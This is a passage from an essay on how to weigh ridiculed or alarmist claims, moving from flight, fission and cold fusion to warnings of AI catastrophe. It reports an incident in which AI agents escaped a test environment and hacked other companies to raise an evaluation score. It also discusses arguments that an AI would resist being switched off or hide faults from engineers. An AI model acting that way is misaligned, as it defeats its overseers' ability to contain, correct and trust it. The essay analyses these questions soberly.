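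Critics can also use the right physical law but get the calculation wrong, as Newcomb did. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton argued that no explosive could send a projectile to the Moon, because a gram needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Arthur C. Clarke replied, in a chapter reprinted as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), that the fuel can burn near the ground and give its energy to a much smaller payload, so the fuel itself does not have to escape.

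An example in nature shows that something is possible, but not that engineers can build it soon. Birds show that heavy objects can fly, and people show that a physical system can play good chess. The lack of a known example is even weaker evidence against a claim. In 1939 nobody knew of a natural nuclear chain reaction, and Frisch at first took the survival of uranium deposits as a sign that none could occur. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained one about two billion years ago.

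A stated mechanism lets other people test a claim. Molina and Rowland named the reactions by which chlorine would destroy ozone, so other chemists could measure each one. Chemists already knew that natural nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle. But a correct mechanism can still leave out something important. Molina and Rowland left out reactions on cloud particles, which made the damage worse, and Ehrlich left out most of the rise in crop yields that prevented the famine he predicted.

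**Independent replication**

The number of laboratories that agree is too crude a test of a claim, because many of the groups that reported excess heat from cold fusion cells could have made the same error about escaping gas. Agreement among predictions of famine was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because writers who extrapolate from the same population figures will reach similar conclusions.

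A real effect tends to become clearer with further study, while one that is not real tends to stay near the limit of what people can detect. Blondlot's N-rays seemed no stronger from ten bricks than from one. In contrast, Frisch detected the fragments from fission directly within weeks of the first chemical evidence. Cold fusion lost evidence as people checked it. Scientific American's *What is the current scientific thinking on cold fusion?* recounts that Pons and Fleischmann had to retract their evidence of gamma rays.

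This criterion would have misled people about ozone. Better measurements led two successive reviews to lower the official forecast of ozone loss shortly before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

A claim is more credible when there is already a trend towards its goal. Chess programs went from losing to a ten-year-old in 1960 to playing respectably in tournaments by 1967, which was a good reason to expect further progress, but not to expect a champion by any particular year. Trends are little help in predicting inventions that depend on a single discovery. There was no trend towards a nuclear chain reaction in 1938, and the discovery of fission changed its prospects almost at once.

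A dismissal is more useful when critics answer the argument. Scott Alexander recalls in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that a friend recommended him a book of studies that supposedly proved extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals and found only people calling the idea absurd, which didn't help him judge the studies. A serious answer also has to address the right version of the claim. Rutherford's objection to proton bombardment was sound, but it did not apply to neutrons.

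### Why Szilard and Ehrlich do not fit

In 1934, it was reasonable for a physicist to give Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction a low probability, because he had no working mechanism. But his reasoning about how the reaction would grow was already sound, and the main doubt was whether any element would release the extra neutrons it needed. Chemists knew of fewer than a hundred elements, so someone could have tested them.

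Ehrlich had arithmetic, a population trend and examples of earlier famines. But population growth would lead to famine only if food production failed to keep up, and he was much more certain of famine than he could justifiably have been of a food shortfall.

No weighting of the criteria can sort these seven cases perfectly. The famine forecast did at least as well as Szilard's idea on every criterion that applied to both, so any total that rewards meeting them will put the famine forecast first. The criteria can still be useful, since meeting one may make a claim more likely to be true without guaranteeing it.

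### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

Clarke divided mistaken denials into two kinds in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a *failure of nerve*, critics have all the relevant facts but do not accept what they imply. His examples include Newcomb, who could have learned the basic facts of flight from Chanute. In a *failure of imagination*, critics reason correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is undiscovered and they do not admit that it might exist.

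Clarke thought failures of imagination deserved less blame. His chapter on them, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), includes the philosopher Auguste Comte's 1835 claim that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out by analysing starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke also put Rutherford's denial of atomic power in this group.

The distinction works well for the vindicated claims in the table. Doubters of flight in 1903 mostly overlooked published facts, while doubters of the chain reaction in 1934 did not know about fission, which had not yet been discovered. Landau avoided a failure of imagination by saying which discovery would change his mind. Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess are harder to classify, because programmers already knew how to search for moves but did not yet have computers fast enough to do it well.

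But we can only classify a denial this way once we know that it was mistaken. Clarke did so with cold fusion without knowing whether the critics were wrong. In a 2004 foreword, available from New Energy Times, he wrote that scepticism had been a failure of imagination in 1989 and had since become a failure of nerve. He believed that experiments had found enough helium to account for the heat, and he doubted that hundreds of qualified scientists could all be deluding themselves. But the helium evidence that proponents submitted to that year's official review was weak, so the critics may have been right.

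Clarke's First Law is also an unreliable test. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Fleischmann was a distinguished chemist of 61 when he announced cold fusion, so under the law he was almost certainly right. Clarke's own record was mixed. In a foreword, he recalled predicting in 1973 that free power was still 50 years away, but electricity was still not free in 2023.

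Richard Woolley, later Britain's Astronomer Royal, was one of the critics Clarke mocked, but he had made a reasonable point. In 1936 he reviewed a book on space travel whose author had reminded readers that people once thought flight impossible. Woolley replied that such an analogy could be misleading. The success of aeroplanes did not show that rockets would reach space, although Woolley was wrong to dismiss rockets as well.

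### When should strangeness not count?

Yudkowsky gives three conditions in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* under which judging by absurdity leads people astray:

1. **They know the underlying laws.** Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, even though most objects fall.
2. **They have other abstract evidence.** His example is studies that he says show no net benefit from extra medical spending. People may reject them because medicine obviously cures.
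3. **Appearances change too much over the period.** He thinks that this usually happens to societies over fifty years, so the real future would look absurd to people today.

The condition about laws best separates the vindicated claims in the table from the rightly dismissed ones. Calculations supported flight and ozone loss, regardless of first impressions. Calculations and first impressions both counted against cold fusion, so rejecting it was not absurdity bias. But no calculation could settle Szilard's idea in 1934, because nobody had measured which elements released extra neutrons.

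Abstract evidence helps with chess, where the record of improving programs was a better guide than the feeling that a machine could never play well. The condition about changing appearances is less useful because it applies to almost any long-range claim about technology. It is a reason to give strangeness less weight, but it doesn't help identify which strange claims are true. Ehrlich's forecast also shows that familiar trends can change.

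Alexander accepts these conditions but objects that they mostly cover rare cases in which someone gives you clear facts, and that the harder problem is deciding on your own whether to look for facts. He suggests checking your calibration, listening when someone you trust challenges you, and occasionally researching a belief you feel sure about. He calls this only part of a "mediocre answer".

He also suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. If you pick a number between one and a million at random, you can safely assume it won't win a lottery. But the Saudi government said it could build Neom, so a sceptic should be able to explain why it would say so if the plan were hopeless. For cold fusion, the sceptic has to explain the measured heat. One explanation, which others can test, is that gas recombined in the cell.

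This question is less helpful when the answer concerns motives. A scientist's reasons for warning about ozone loss don't affect the chemistry, so calling the warning a scare story, as critics did, was not evidence against it. Alexander admits that his suggestion resembles a kind of argument he dislikes, in which people assume someone is wrong and then explain why that person holds the belief.

### How hindsight distorts the criteria

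Anyone who draws up criteria from these cases already knows how they ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of knowing the outcome in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true, although only one was. Everyone then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

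These were the average estimates from one group of students who read about the war:

| Ending | Estimate by people told no ending | Estimate by people told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 percent | 57.2 percent |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 percent | 38.4 percent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 percent | 48.0 percent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 percent | 27.0 percent |

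In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made, the reported ending seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they had not known the ending, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, people guessed the answers of students who did not know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Likewise, someone who knows that aeroplanes fly may find Chanute's engine weights more decisive than they seemed in 1894. Yudkowsky argues on Overcoming Bias that people notice the three factors that would have predicted an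 event and forget "factors 4 through 117", which distracted everyone at the time.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a 2021 success by Chen and colleagues, who tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failure from 2024, but its description is so similar to Seda's study that it may be the same one. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977, testing 608 people and finding an effect of 0.4. Hindsight bias therefore seems to be real, but its size in this kind of experiment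 is uncertain.

People could also choose criteria that happen to fit, even if hindsight did not affect their judgement of any single case. There are 63 ways to choose one or more of the six features in the table, and only seven claims to test them on. Someone could add a new question, such as whether people could change the trend in time. That would lower the score for famine, but also for ozone loss, since governments did change that trend.

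### Testing the criteria on fresh cases

A fair test would set the criteria first and then apply them to claims whose outcomes the scorers do not know. Researchers could collect every claim about a new technology in several old volumes of a journal, including the forgotten ones. They would summarise each claim using only documents from the time and remove the names. *Cold Fusion* (Cramer, 1989) is the kind of document they could use, because it was written on 5 May, about six months before the government panel reported. Anyone who recognised a claim would not score it, and a separate group would decide which claims had come true.

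Suppose that researchers collect 400 claims, of which 20 came true, and find a stated mechanism in

- 12 of the 20 true claims, or 60 percent, and
- 76 of the 380 false claims, or 20 percent.

A mechanism is useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But only 12 of the 88 claims with a mechanism are true, so having one would raise a claim's probability from 5 percent to about 14 percent, and the claim would still be unlikely to be true.

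The researchers would need hundreds of claims because so few strange ones come true. They should also check whether the criteria overlap. For example, a claim with a mechanism may be more likely to attract replications, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios could count the same evidence twice. They could instead score current claims and wait for the results, which takes longer but rules out hindsight.

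### Believing a claim and investigating it

A claim can be worth investigating long before it is worth believing. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated the "context of acceptance" from the "context of pursuit". *Rationally warranted promise* treats pursuit as an economic question. In a simple version, a test is worth its cost if

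p × d × V > C

where p is the probability that the claim is true, d is the chance that the test would reveal it, V is the value of finding out, and C is the cost. Szilard thought that he could test all the elements for about £2,000. Suppose that his idea had a 1 percent chance of being right, that the search had a 50 percent chance of finding a suitable element if one existed, and that the discovery would have been worth £1 million. The expected benefit was then £5,000, so a person who was 99 percent sure that Szilard was wrong should still have paid for the search.

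A commenter on Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias essay pointed out that it can be right to bet against each absurd prediction but wrong to bet that all of them will fail. If 100 unrelated claims each have a 2 percent chance of being true, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one is. A funder could therefore doubt every claim and still pay for cheap tests of several.

The case for testing a claim weakens as careful experiments fail to support it. It made sense to test cold fusion in 1989, because the experiment was fairly cheap and success would have been extremely valuable. Each good negative result made the claim less likely to be true, so another experiment of the same kind was worth less. A new method could still be worth trying if it tested something that earlier experiments had missed, such as palladium with a higher deuterium content. A large promised benefit does not justify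 funding by itself, since perpetual motion machines promise one too.

Acting on a claim can require much stronger evidence than investigating it, especially if the action is irreversible. Someone in 1968 who gave mass famine only a 20 percent chance had good reason to pay for wheat research, which would be useful anyway, but that estimate could not justify sterilising people by force.

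## Do past cases of mistaken ridicule support warnings of AI catastrophe?

Past cases of mistaken ridicule show that a warning about AI can sound absurd and still be right, but they don't make it more likely to be right. People who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone cite flight and the nuclear chain reaction mostly to show that first impressions are unreliable. Readers can easily take these examples to mean that ridicule is a sign the warning is right. Both cases also concern what a technology could do, and an AI system that could cause a catastrophe might never cause one.

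### A weak argument and a strong one

The weak argument has two premises:

1. Experts dismissed some claims as absurd that later proved true.
2. If this has happened even once, sounding absurd does not prove a claim false.

It follows that a warning of AI catastrophe could be true even if it sounds absurd. The strong argument needs more:

1. Experts ridiculed flight and the chain reaction, and both came true.
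2. People ridicule warnings of AI catastrophe.
3. Ridiculed claims come true more often than similar claims that nobody ridicules.

It concludes that ridicule makes the warnings more probable.

The selection problem does not undermine the weak argument, because a single counterexample, such as Goddard's rocket, disproves a general rule no matter how hard someone searched for it. The strong argument fails at its third premise, which nobody can establish without counting the ridiculed claims that people have forgotten.

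The weak argument is still useful against someone who rules out AI catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction. But it applies equally to every strange warning, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, suggested in a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting?* that hand-picked cases can be informative if they come from a small set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2 percent of important advances did, even if someone picked those two because they were surprising.

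This reasoning is sound, but all 100 advances happened. The 2 percent is the share of successful technologies that surprised people, while the strong argument depends on the share of dismissed technologies that succeeded. That share is two in ten if people dismissed eight others that never arrived, but two in a thousand if they dismissed 998 others. Flight also surprised fewer people than the story suggests, since Chanute and other engineers expected it.

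### The Szilard story in Yudkowsky and Soares's material

In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw limited morals from the Szilard story and do not make the strong argument. Besides their warning about first intuitions, they think the story shows that someone can occasionally see that a technology is possible before everyone else does. They reject the moral that we should worry about every remote possibility that might kill us. They do not consider Fermi's 10 percent remote, and they write that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about.

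But they tell the story misleadingly. They go from Szilard's idea in September 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" in early 1939 without mentioning that chemists discovered fission in between. They also describe Hitler as Germany's "new chancellor" when Fermi first heard the idea, though Hitler had been chancellor for six years when Fermi said "Nuts!"

Leaving out fission makes it seem that Szilard knew in 1933 that a chain reaction was possible, when he had not yet found an element that would sustain one. It also makes Fermi look better than he should, because he had much stronger evidence in 1939.

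In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares answer defenders of Fermi who suggest that he might have doubted chain reactions because the Earth would already have exploded if they were possible. They correctly reply that engineers can arrange atoms on purpose, so the Earth's survival is not strong evidence against a reactor. They also accuse the defenders of "inventing reasons", but Frisch and Rutherford did reason this way, even though there is no sign that Fermi did.

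In a weaker reply in the same footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Fermi's mistake that people can always find equally plausible arguments against things that are true. They are judging an argument by how things turned out. A physicist who doubts ten untested reactions for the same good reason, and is right about nine, did not reason badly about the tenth. People can find plausible arguments for false claims just as easily, as the supporters of cold fusion did, so readers who accept this lesson should be equally wary of arguments that AI will kill everyone.

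### What Yudkowsky, Ord and Russell use the cases for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used the examples of flight and fission to argue that researchers should not wait for an unmistakable sign that AGI is near before they work on making it safe, because no such sign will come.

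One of Yudkowsky's examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The evidence is Wright's own recollection in a 1908 speech, and *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that he may have embellished it or merely been expressing frustration. Yudkowsky grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but he argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

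Yudkowsky has better evidence from a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave it a 50 percent chance within 121 years, while others were asked about every *task* and gave it the same chance within 44 years. The questions are nearly equivalent, so the 77-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm basis for either date.

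The nuclear case fits Yudkowsky's claim less well. Physicists did get a sign in 1939, and within weeks of the news of fission several were looking for extra neutrons. But Fermi and Szilard still disagreed about what to do, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects for AI.

Toby Ord uses the same cases in *The Precipice* to argue only that people should not bet their lives on an expert's denial. His more recent views show that this argument does not depend on thinking AI catastrophe is likely or imminent. He told Wiblin (2026) on a podcast that he doubts self-improving AI will cause an intelligence explosion, and he gives a median date of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world. But he cannot rule out that such AI will arrive within nine months, and he supports a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Szilard wanted precautions for a similar reason.

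Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, also tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he says the official view of atomic energy went "from never to sixteen hours". Szilard had the idea within those sixteen hours, but a working reactor took another nine years. Russell immediately adds that he doesn't think the same thing could happen with AI, because it needs more than one breakthrough.

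*Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applies Clarke's First Law to Russell, who was 58 and certainly distinguished when he wrote that superintelligent AI is possible. The law is unreliable, as Fleischmann's case shows. Even if it were reliable, it would support only Russell's claim that such AI is possible, not his claim that it would be dangerous.

### From capability to catastrophe

A warning that AI will kill everyone is correct only if at least four things are true. The table gives invented probabilities for two people who agree about capability but disagree about the rest. Each probability is conditional on everything above it in the table being true.

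| Step | What has to happen | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI becomes able to overpower humanity | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Goals | It pursues something incompatible with human survival | 30 percent | 90 percent |
| Control | Its developers fail to correct or stop it | 30 percent | 90 percent |
| Response | Governments and companies fail to prevent the disaster | 50 percent | 90 percent |
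| All four | | About 2 percent | About 36 percent |

Suppose that the history of flight convinces both people that the capability is certain to arrive. The doubter's estimate rises to 4.5 percent and the believer's to 73 percent. Both have doubled, but the believer's is still 16 times as high. Their disagreement is about goals, control and response, and the Wright brothers' success tells them nothing about those. (The numbers only show where the two disagree. Anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and guessing low at each.)

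The nuclear case is similar. Szilard was right that a chain reaction could power a bomb, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the nuclear world war that Morgenthau called unavoidable has not happened. The ozone warning is a better precedent for a warning of harm that proved correct. Molina and Rowland convinced people by naming reactions that other chemists could measure, not by citing past cases of mistaken ridicule.

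Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues directly for the steps about goals and control. He expects a machine with a fixed objective to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once switched off. He also expects it to ignore anything people value that the objective leaves out. He doesn't expect intelligence to correct this, just as making a self-driving car a better driver would not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

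Russell's argument shows that a very intelligent machine could have harmful goals, but not how often training would produce such a machine. It also depends on the machine relentlessly pursuing a fixed objective, which may be a poor description of systems that learn from human writing.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the steps about goals and control without denying that AI could become extremely capable. They founded Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. They therefore expect an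 AI's goals to stay much closer to what its trainers intended.

Barnett and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers will get only one try, because safety methods tested on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They compare systems at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems at each stage, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes.

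Those examples are hand-picked too, and an AI system, unlike a car, might deliberately hide faults from its engineers. Gradual progress helps only if the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones and developers take the time to fix them. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what evidence would count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. If harmful behaviour supports their theory and friendly behaviour hardly counts against it, they should say in advance what would. A commenter on the essay replied that some dangers, such as skilled deception during training, might appear only in very capable systems. That may be true, but the history of mocked inventors is no evidence for it, so the claim has to be argued from how training works.

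The last step, response, depends on what people choose to do, so a forecast can be right about a future ability but wrong about whether people will use it. Ord told Wiblin that many intellectuals between 1880 and 1920 assumed people would deliberately change the genetic makeup of future generations once they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it this way, which Ord attributes to a change in moral attitudes.

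### How far do failed "machines will never" claims carry over?

The failed claims about chess, Go and conversation are good evidence against flat denials that machines can reach a given level of skill. Russell quotes a report in which a group of AI researchers say that superhuman robots are probably not "even possible", and he objects that the report gives no argument. Dreyfus did give arguments, but he was still wrong about what digital computers could do.

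The reassurance that "we can always just switch it off" is also a claim about skill, because it assumes that a machine will never be able to prevent it. Russell replies that this is like expecting to beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. But Kellin Pelrine did beat a top Go program, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found, so a machine can be superhuman and still have a flaw that people can exploit. However, the researchers could practise against the program as often as they liked, which might not be possible with a dangerous AI.

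Correct predictions about what machines can do don't show what they will want. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that AI systems will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Deep Blue's victory is not evidence against his argument, because it showed only that a computer could play chess extremely well.

Hofstadter and Kasparov went wrong by assuming that a machine with one human ability must have others. People make a similar mistake when they expect a superintelligent AI to crave power because ambitious people do, or to become kind because it is wise. Russell avoids this mistake by arguing that a machine would protect itself merely because it has a goal.

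### Do people still ridicule the warnings?

Prominent AI researchers ridiculed the warnings in the 2010s. Russell quotes Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who likened the fear to that of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms.

By 2026 many people who build AI took at least part of the warning seriously. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across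 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

The statement is weaker than a forecast of catastrophe. It asks for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and it does not mention human extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, a strong supporter, thinks this allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some signatories had doubts even about the request. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but preferred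 a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The signatures are therefore good evidence that well-informed people worry about losing control of AI, but not that they all consider a catastrophe likely. The signatories also did not judge the risk independently, since many are colleagues who read the same research. They may also overestimate how much their own work will change the world.

One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison is useful because it identifies the key question of whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one. Szilard and Fermi could answer the corresponding question about uranium by counting neutrons. Gao's comment includes no such measurement for AI, and Ord expects the process of AI building better AI to fizzle out.

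The warnings still have prominent critics. In 2026, Mueller classed them with earlier false alarms, and Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's approach "more theology than science". But these critics give reasons, and it is no longer plausible that experts simply laugh at the warnings. The strong argument's second premise is therefore out of date, at least for the general warning about losing control. Respectability doesn't make the warnings true, though, since Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine was also respectable.

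### AI agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed environment during testing and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

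This is direct evidence about control, because the developers failed to contain systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It is also relevant to part of the step about goals, because the agents pursued their assigned objective by means nobody had authorised, which is the kind of failure Russell described. But it does not show that the agents wanted to kill people or gain power for its own sake, or that a more capable system could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

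OpenAI discovered what had happened and paused model training, which somewhat supports the view that weaker systems will reveal problems while people can still correct them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. They may not, because each company risks falling behind if it slows down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* gave this risk as the reason for asking a government to help.

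## Do past false alarms count against warnings of AI catastrophe?

Past false alarms are a reason to doubt a warning if you know nothing else about it, but they are weak evidence against a warning backed by its own arguments. People who dismiss the fear of AI cite false alarms about overpopulation, coffee or the millennium bug, much as people who share the fear cite flight and the nuclear chain reaction, which skeptics wrongly dismissed. The track record of extinction predictions is especially hard to judge, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

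### The case from past false alarms

Human Progress (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, whose forecast of mass famine failed. The article opens with Ehrlich's prediction from over fifty years earlier, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which sounds like a warning about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds superhumanly intelligent AI, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. The article calls both men fatalists and says people want to take them seriously because they keep respectable company.

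The comparison is strongest on the harm that false alarms cause. Fear of overpopulation contributed to China's one-child policy as well as the forced sterilisation in India. The author expects that halting AI research would also lead to deaths, by delaying new drugs.

The article also makes an argument about AI itself. Yudkowsky compares people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. The article replies that a program can improve at chess by playing itself millions of times because chess has narrow limits and is easy to simulate, but that the real world has neither property. This objection does not depend on Ehrlich's record.

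The author asks for a date after which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and expects never to get one. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, but he once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of them will turn five in 2027 or 2028. Their survival would count more heavily against him if the chance he had in mind was small, but it would not refute him, because he gave them a fair chance.

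Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 essay in Palladium describes a pattern in popular fears of technological apocalypse:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went to an extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them publish a vivid account of how this could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats.
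4. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument.

One of Landau-Taylor's examples involves Szilard, whom both sides can cite because he also foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. In 1950 Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose fallout would stay lethal for years. Many people came to fear that such bombs could kill everyone. Landau-Taylor objects that weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth, and nobody ever built the bomb.

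Landau-Taylor's best point is that the public wants stories of apocalypse, so some will become popular whether or not they are true. A warning's popularity is therefore poor evidence for it. He concludes that people should judge each warning on its technical merits and insist on a complete argument, including reasons to think the danger is coming soon and not just possible. But warnings that become popular and then fade are not necessarily false, because the public would also lose interest in a real danger that took fifty years to arrive.

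### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world hasn't ended. Marcus fears that people will have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives. In the fable, the wolf does come after the false alarms. Marcus's worry is a reason to be careful about when to raise the alarm, but it doesn't show there is no danger.

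A critic who says someone raised a false alarm needs to point to a prediction that failed. One writer who worries about AI asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the writer's views. The request did turn up some premature proposals. For example, one organisation had wanted strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations because they might threaten human existence, although companies had already released models above that threshold.

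People can propose a rule without predicting a disaster, just as they can require fire exits without predicting a fire. But others will trust them less if they keep proposing rules for systems that turn out to be harmless. The same writer suggested that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. Human Progress asked for this kind of answer, though the deadline commits only the writer who proposed it.

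How much an AI model's harmless release counts against a warning depends on what the warning predicted. If someone had given each new model a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 20 harmless releases would be only about 12 percent. But someone who expected danger only from much more capable AI would also have expected those releases to be harmless, so the releases are not evidence against that view. People who hold it should say what an AI would have to be able to do before its harmless release would count against it.

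### The coffee panic

One argument that AI will be safe is that people once feared coffee too, and coffee turned out to be safe. According to algon33's *The doomers were right*, Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to fears about coffee. In 2024, Scott Alexander considered several ways to read this argument, trying to work out how anyone could find it convincing.

Someone who cites past false alarms against warnings of AI catastrophe may be relying on a general rule. If the rule is that most technologies do not go wrong, it does not cover overpopulation and global cooling, which people also cite as false alarms but which are not technologies. If the rule is that the world never ends, it does not cover them either, because those fears were about many people dying, not everyone. A rule that mass death never happens would be false, since many people died in the Black Death, the Second World War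 and the AIDS epidemic.

The false alarm about coffee shows that a fear can be mistaken. That refutes only people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few are. Alexander adds that you can be very confident of losing the lottery even though somebody once won it.

People may bring up the coffee panic to remind others of needless panics like those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder counts against warnings about AI only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this. Saying that people are biased towards panic doesn't show it either, since they may also be biased towards ignoring frightening problems.

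**Past false alarms could be treated as one piece of evidence among many.** Alexander compares this argument to saying that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Suppose a war has 100 important aspects, and the eventual winner is better in 60 of them and the loser in 40. If you pick one aspect at random and Russia is better in it, a Russian victory becomes somewhat more likely, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But someone looking for Russian advantages would find one whether Russia was going to win or lose, so their example is almost no evidence of who will win.

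Alexander then noticed that he had liked Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard, which has the same form. His objections apply equally to every story of a mocked inventor. Goddard's story could remind listeners of perpetual motion as easily as of the Wright brothers.

### Did the mocked warnings come true?

The coffee story may not be a false alarm. Alexander notes that rulers feared people might plot revolutions in coffee houses, and that people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. algon33 makes the same point about other warnings that people now laugh at. Machines did put textile workers out of a job. Socrates warned that books would weaken memory, and few people now recite epic poems by heart.

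This essay judges each warning by what the person giving it cared about. Someone who valued recitation would think the world had lost something important, even if books were worth it. But algon33 concedes that many warnings were exaggerated. People said that coffee houses would destroy society when they could have said that rebels would meet there. Only the narrower warning meets the standard used earlier for a vindicated claim.

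Some of the scoring is also generous. People once warned that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to worship devils, and algon33 counts them as partly right because orcs and devils are popular as fictional heroes. A commenter replied that liking an orc is not Satanism, which has remained a niche religion. The commenter accused algon33 of cherry-picking and listed failed predictions, including the Rapture and mass destruction from the millennium bug. That list is also hand-picked, although the commenter did ask for unbiased data.

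Another commenter pointed out that the essay's examples are mostly about social decline, whereas the warnings about AI are about mass death. Even if every warning of social decline had come true, that would be little evidence about the risk of extinction.

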